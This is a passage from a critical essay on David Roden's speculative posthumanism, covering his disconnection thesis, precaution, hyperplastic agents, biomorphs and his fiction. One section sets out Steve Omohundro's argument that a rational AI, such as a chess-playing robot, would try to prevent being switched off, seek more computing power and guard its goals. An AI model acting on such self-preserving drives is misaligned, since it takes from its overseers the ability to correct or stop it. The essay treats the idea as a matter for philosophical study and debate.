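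If posthumans might lack selves and beliefs, it is unclear what would make them agents. Roden's answer is "functional autonomy". He wants an account of agency that does not depend on human psychology, so that even something non-living could be an agent if it functioned independently enough. This fits the disconnection thesis, which is also about what a thing can do without us rather than how it thinks.

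Raus objects that being an agent is not the same as being a *moral* agent. He argues that when Roden does discuss morality, he relies on a view descended from Kant, in which autonomous beings choose their principles by reflecting on them. Posthumans who reflected better than we do might then be more moral than we are, and Raus complains that this leaves out emotion and moral motivation. The complaint about emotion is only partly fair, since Roden had listed emotions and attachments in the earlier chapter among the things autonomy probably requires. He had also said since 2010 that posthumans might fall outside our moral concepts altogether, so he can hardly have meant that functional autonomy guarantees good behaviour. But the distinction between agency and moral agency matters more than Roden allows. A powerful agent that no moral reason could move would be a danger to everyone around it,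 and the book's account of agency doesn't help anyone tell such a being from a benign one.

In the seventh chapter, Roden argues that technology is not under anyone's control and has no goal of its own, because each technique tends to speed up the development of others, often in distant fields, and nobody coordinates the many small causes of progress. As Raus puts it, we might not realise we are crossing a bridge until we are on the other side. Roden's evidence supports this claim about foresight better than the claim about control, since people often restrict a technology once they have seen its effects, even if they did not predict them. A disconnection would be an exception only if the first one were already irreversible.

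### Precaution

Roden expects a disconnection to be an emergent event that nobody could predict from the starting conditions without letting the process run its course, although after one disconnection people might be able to predict others like it. So we could evaluate posthumans only once some existed. Since we have a duty to evaluate them, Roden concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves. In the 2011 abstract he preferred becoming to making, because people who changed themselves could shape posthuman life rather than merely witness it.

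Roden acknowledges that a disconnection might kill everyone, which makes his position sound reckless. He describes Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious being to keep up and inhabited planets are ground up for more productive uses. The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing something that might cause great public harm, and nobody could prove in advance that a disconnection would be safe.

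In 2011 Roden answered that precaution makes sense only where we know the worst case, and that speculative posthumanism rules out such knowledge. He ended by recommending "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". This is the weakest argument in the project. We can know that human extinction is possible and would be terrible for humans without knowing anything about the inner lives of posthumans. Roden can say at most, as he does in the chapter, that we can't assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. That may be true, but we can't assume it would be better either, and waiting leaves the question open in a way that extinction does not. If the purpose of the experiment is to let us judge the result, some of us also have to survive it.

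The published chapter is more careful. Roden points out that a very strict precautionary principle, one that forbids any technology with uncertain long-run effects, would rule out nearly every decision about technology, including a decision to give it up, which could be just as disastrous. A reasonable version would require some evidence of danger first. Roden thinks such evidence will appear only when a technology is close to producing a disconnection. Nobody could have foreseen the effects of computer programming from George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work on logic in the nineteenth century. He concludes that trying to bring about posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

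That is a long way from an affirmative ethic, and a cautious reader could accept most of it, letting research continue until the danger becomes apparent and then stopping. But *Posthuman Life* makes stopping look much harder, because on its account of technology the warning will probably come too late. Roden takes this as a reason to doubt that precaution can work, but it seems at least as good a reason to take precautions earlier.

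The book's optimistic ending surprised Raus. Searle thought the book gave too little guidance on existential risks, which would end posthuman futures as well as human ones. He suggested that any posthumans we create should suffer less than we do, and he worried most about those that might emerge from military or corporate competition, where most of the money goes. Neither concern requires knowing beforehand what a posthuman would be like.

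## The blog Enemy Industry, public talks and later writing

Roden's blog, Enemy Industry, shares its subtitle with *Posthuman Life*. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* gives the subtitle as "philosophy at the edge of the human". In 2016 the blog had its own .net domain, and Roden later moved it to WordPress. He used it for quick replies, like the one to Evan Thompson, and for arguing about other people's work. For example, Utopia or Dystopia's *Stalinism as Transhumanism* recommends a discussion on Enemy Industry of some controversial essays by Steve Fuller.

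Roden used some of the posts in his academic writing. One from September 2020 discusses the philosopher Philip Goff and panpsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience. Roden cites it in a later chapter to support the claim that people may have no access to the experiential properties of their own matter, even if panpsychism is true. In two older posts, from 2016 and 2018, he moves towards the more radical position of his later papers. Both appeared on synthetic zerØ, a blog that reposted or discussed his work between 2014 and 2020.

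He also spoke to audiences outside philosophy departments. In November 2012 he gave a keynote at Beyond AI: Artificial Dreams, a conference at the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen, and in 2012 and 2013 he spoke at the Institut Français's Nuit de la Philosophie in London. On 25 October 2014 he presented the ideas of *Posthuman Life* to the London Futurists. Roden's CV lists the venue as University College London, but the Open University's philosophy blog lists it as Birkbeck. Birkbeck is more likely, because the Open University posted its notice two days after the event.

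### Omohundro's drives and the hyperplastic agent

In 2013 Roden wrote four short pieces for *h+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication. "Aristotelian Posthumans", "A Manifesto of Speculative Posthumanism" and "The Analytic of the Vile" appeared in February, and "Posthuman Hyperplasticity: Smearing Omohundro's Basic AI Drives" appeared in December.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argues that intelligent machines with very different goals would still behave alike in some ways. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it is rational, it does whatever it expects to serve that goal best. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its game. It has a reason to rewrite its own program too, but only in ways that keep its goal. It judges each proposed change by its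 current goal, and a successor that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and his list also includes replication and efficiency.

If he is right, we already know something important about machines far more capable than us, which is the kind of advance knowledge Roden thinks we lack.

In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. He also assumes, as many philosophers of mind do, that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer the mental facts from the physical ones. A hyperplastic agent could therefore work out every physical effect of a change to its circuits and still not know whether it would afterwards want to sail round the world. Roden concludes that such an agent would have no use for ideas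 like belief and desire.

He doesn't mention Omohundro in that paper, but its argument conflicts with Omohundro's. Omohundro's chess robot has to check that each upgrade preserves its goal. If it can't tell from its circuits what goal it will have, it can't check this, and might delete its chess goal while reorganizing its memory.

But Roden moves too quickly from "irreducible" to "unpredictable". Anaesthetists can't derive unconsciousness from the chemistry of their drugs, yet they know which drugs produce it. A machine could similarly learn about itself by altering a copy of itself and watching what the copy did. It could interpret the copy much as Davidson's visitor interprets the Germans, though it would then need the ideas of belief and desire after all. It could also leave alone the parts its goal depends on. Omohundro's argument gives it a motive to do so, since an agent that cares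 about chess has good reason not to make every change to itself that it can.

Some of the other drives would survive even if goal preservation did not. Roden returned to the subject in "Nietzschean Hyperagents", a chapter in a collection that Schussler edited after a conference in Cluj in June 2024. He says that such an agent would have to choose changes that didn't kill it or destroy its plasticity. That is self-protection, and the modelling it requires would use a lot of computing power. Roden's objection works best against the idea that a goal stays unchanged in one part of a machine while everything else improves. If a goal depends on the whole system, no part is safe to alter, and a copy that behaves well in tests may behave differently later.

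### Agents that nobody could recognise

The hyperplastic agent gave Roden a reason to reconsider his argument in "The Disconnection Thesis" against the "radical alien", a being no human could ever understand. In "Dark Posthumanism", a 2016 blog post, he wrote that some possible posthumans might be radical aliens after all. He borrowed from the novelist China Miéville's account of Weird fiction, in which the alien is close by, "right up tentacular in your face", rather than a remote god. He called such posthumans "effectively" uninterpretable, which is a weaker claim than saying that no interpreter could ever succeed. The two positions are therefore compatible, though the emphasis has changed.

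*Disconnection at the Limit* turns this into a general position. What Roden calls bounded posthumanism sets conditions that any posthuman agent must meet. Daryl Wennemann, for example, holds that true agents are persons, who can answer to a moral community for what they do. On his view, even a robot with a bizarre body would resemble us in that respect. Unbounded posthumanism, which Roden defends, rejects all limits set in advance, whether they come from human experience or human social practice.

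Roden relies on the dark phenomena of his 2013 paper to argue against limits drawn from experience. He challenges limits drawn from social practice by asking what makes a piece of behaviour a practice, something people can do correctly or incorrectly. He thinks the most plausible answer is that a competent interpreter would judge it to be one. But then the theory relies on an interpreter whose own agency it hasn't explained. This is a fair complaint about the theory's completeness, but it doesn't establish that there could be agents outside all social practices. A defender might also say that interpreters belong to practices too and accept the circle.

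In *Posthuman Life*, the one condition Roden kept for agency was that an agent is a system that maintains itself. He drops it in the 2018 paper because nothing about a hyperplastic agent need stay constant except its plasticity. He presents the difficulty this creates as a conversation between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla holds that there may be agents nobody could recognise as agents. Charybdis finds this absurd because a concept can't cover things it doesn't apply to. Roden thinks siding with Charybdis doesn't help, because "agent" would then mean only whatever our habits lead us to call one.

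This creates a serious problem for his theory. He had restricted disconnection to agents because otherwise every shipwreck and discarded phone would become posthuman on losing its human use. Without a criterion of agency he can't exclude them, and he accepts that the disconnection thesis no longer gives anyone a principled way to identify a disconnection. It would be reasonable not to go this far, because Roden admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours, and a creature that may be impossible is a weak reason to give up the theory's only test.

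In the chapter in Schussler's collection, where he calls the creature a hyperagent, he tries to put the case on a firmer footing. He begins with two claims about agency. One is Davidson's, that an observer can in favourable circumstances tell what an agent believes, wants and intends. The other is that improving an agent's agency always produces an agent. Suppose someone's power to alter themselves grew until they became a hyperagent. By the second claim they would still be an agent, and by the first they would not, as nobody could read their mind. Roden concludes that our concept of agency is incoherent and so can't set limits on posthumans. (His CV also lists a 2023 video called "The End of Agency".)

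Both claims are open to question. Roden gets his result from Davidson only by reading "observer" as "human observer", although he insisted in 2011 that being interpretable in principle differs from being interpretable by us. The second claim is doubtful because having more of an ability can leave a person worse off. For example, someone who could revise every intention at every moment might never carry one out.

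Roden then considers three arguments that hyperagents are impossible. The first is that anything without beliefs and desires isn't an agent, which he dismisses because it presupposes the concept in dispute. The second is that a being without reason would soon destroy itself through its own modifications. Roden answers that it would need reliable models of itself rather than reasons, and that such models, like maps, can be reliable without being rational.

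He takes the third argument, from computational complexity, most seriously. Computer scientists call a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose a hyperagent has *N* parts that could go in *N* places, and must find the arrangements in which it survives. There are *N*! arrangements (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1). With only 60 parts, there are more arrangements than atoms in the observable universe, far too many to check one by one.

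Roden replies by comparing hyperagents with humans. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt studied how to divide a set of beliefs into those to accept and those to reject so that the accepted ones fit together as well as possible. They showed that this is at least as hard as a well-known problem in graph theory that has no known fast general method, and most computer scientists think none exists. People still keep their beliefs fairly coherent, so their brains must do something other than an exhaustive search, and a hyperagent might also manage without one.

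The comparison helps less than it seems to. If a problem is hard in this sense, no fast method solves every case exactly, so people presumably make do with beliefs that cohere roughly. That is good enough for beliefs, but an agent asking whether a change will kill it could die from one wrong answer. It could proceed in small steps from a state it knows to be safe, but it would then be much more conservative than the creature Roden first described.

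Roden raises a further problem in a footnote. A hyperagent needs a model of itself, and if the model is one of its parts, it seems to need a model of the model, and so on without end. He suggests that sealing the model off from the parts the agent can alter would be one way to avoid this regress. But that gives the hyperagent a protected core, which is close to what Omohundro's robot had.

### Biomorphs

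If no theory can describe posthumans in advance, people can learn about them only by making some. Roden had said this for years, but in the 2018 paper it became nearly his whole position. He found a model for it in the French philosopher François Laruelle, whose "non-philosophy" treats philosophical systems as raw material for uses such as art or politics, rather than as accounts of reality. Laruelle thinks all philosophers take for granted their right to divide up the world. He thinks even deconstructionists do this when they separate sameness from radical difference.

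Roden agreed with Laruelle only in part. In "Against Non-Philosophical Humanism", a 2018 blog post, he points out that Laruelle introduces "the Real" as something with no relation to thought, and then identifies it with the human. John Ó Maoilearca defends this identification as a way of resisting the many systems that have defined and judged human beings. Roden objects that it assumes there will always be humans behind the definitions, whereas extinction or disconnection could remove them. That is a good objection to a theory about the long-run future, though it matters less to someone who wants to protect people from being defined and judged now.

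The same post describes posthuman bodies as "deformations of human bodies", where "human" means only whatever the process starts from. Roden calls these deformations "bio-morphisms", and two years later he titled his chapter for *The Bloomsbury Handbook of Posthumanism* "Posthuman: Critical, Speculative, Biomorphic". He later explains a biomorph as a diagram of possible bodies whose powers nobody has determined. His examples come mostly from art: the fetishists in J. G. Ballard's novel *Crash*, the performances of Stelarc and Orlan, and writing that breaks down into glitches or meaningless marks.

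Bogna Konior interviewed Roden for the first issue of Oraxiom, a journal of non-philosophy she helped to edit. The interview, *Non-Philosophy and Speculative Posthumanism* (Konior and Roden, 2020), covers biomorphism, pain, technology and human agency. In it, Roden calls the range of possible bodies "doll space" and says we have no access to it "prior to making it".

In the Nietzsche chapter, Roden considers why anyone would want to make such things. He takes up a 2009 debate in which the philosopher Stefan Sorgner argued that no single idea of the good applies to all humans, let alone to posthumans, but that people who want power have an interest in enhancing themselves. Roden says that his own 2010 article began as a response to Sorgner, and calls that first attempt "somewhat confused". He now thinks Sorgner's justification fails for posthumans, because radical alteration might remove the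 self whose power was supposed to grow. The remaining motive is "xenophilia", a bare desire to become other. Roden calls this desire "counter-ethical" and acknowledges that it is risky. He writes that the alien might give us the posthuman equivalent of a fish pedicure, or might torture our uploaded minds for ever.

This is more consistent than the "affirmative ethic" he recommended in 2011, since he no longer claims that we ought to want the experiment. But it gives people who don't already want the experiment no reason to want it, and they would share the risk. Roden also describes xenophilia as a drive inherent in modern technology rather than a state of individual minds, which is hard to reconcile with his view that technology has no purpose. In the same chapter he supports that view by arguing that techniques pass from one use to another. For example, physicists built interferometers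 to look for the ether, and engineers later put them in the guidance systems of aircraft and rockets. This shows that nobody controls where a technique ends up, but not that anything is driving it towards the posthuman.

### Fiction

Roden began writing fiction some years before he had a theory of biomorphs. *Letters from the Ocean Terminus* (2016), which he wrote for *DIS Magazine*, mixes philosophy with science fiction and horror. Its narrator writes to someone who has created an algorithm called Red Tower, after a story by Thomas Ligotti, and shut it in an abandoned goldmine under the tundra. The algorithm searches for new forms of life, and then for new ways of searching. Throughout the fragments, Roden uses Sarah Connor's voice-over from *Terminator 2* and scenes from a film about a time traveller who witnesses his own death. In the middle, he states the disconnection thesis almost as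 he would in a journal article. The effect is uneven, but the form suits the idea because readers keep losing track of who is speaking and what kind of body the speaker has.

The two books that followed, both from the small press Schism, go further in this direction. *Snuff Memories* (2021) is a novella about a war fought across time by what Roden calls the vicious "moral powers" of the universe. He describes it as a glitch piece, in which a body that can no longer find its way in the world must repeatedly accept its own suicide. Roden offers *Xenoerotics* (2023), a collection, as an example of how biomorphs work in art. Foreign Objekt, an online arts platform, held panel discussions of both books.

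The novella draws on an idea from R. Scott Bakker, a novelist who interviewed Roden for the website Figure/Ground in 2015. Bakker thinks people understand one another through shortcuts that work only in familiar surroundings. When the surroundings change too much, people enter "crash space", where the shortcuts still seem to apply but no longer work. Roden gives a current example in the Nietzsche chapter. Fluent conversation used to distinguish beings with minds from things without them, but neural networks that converse fluently have put that test in doubt. He does not say whether such networks have minds.
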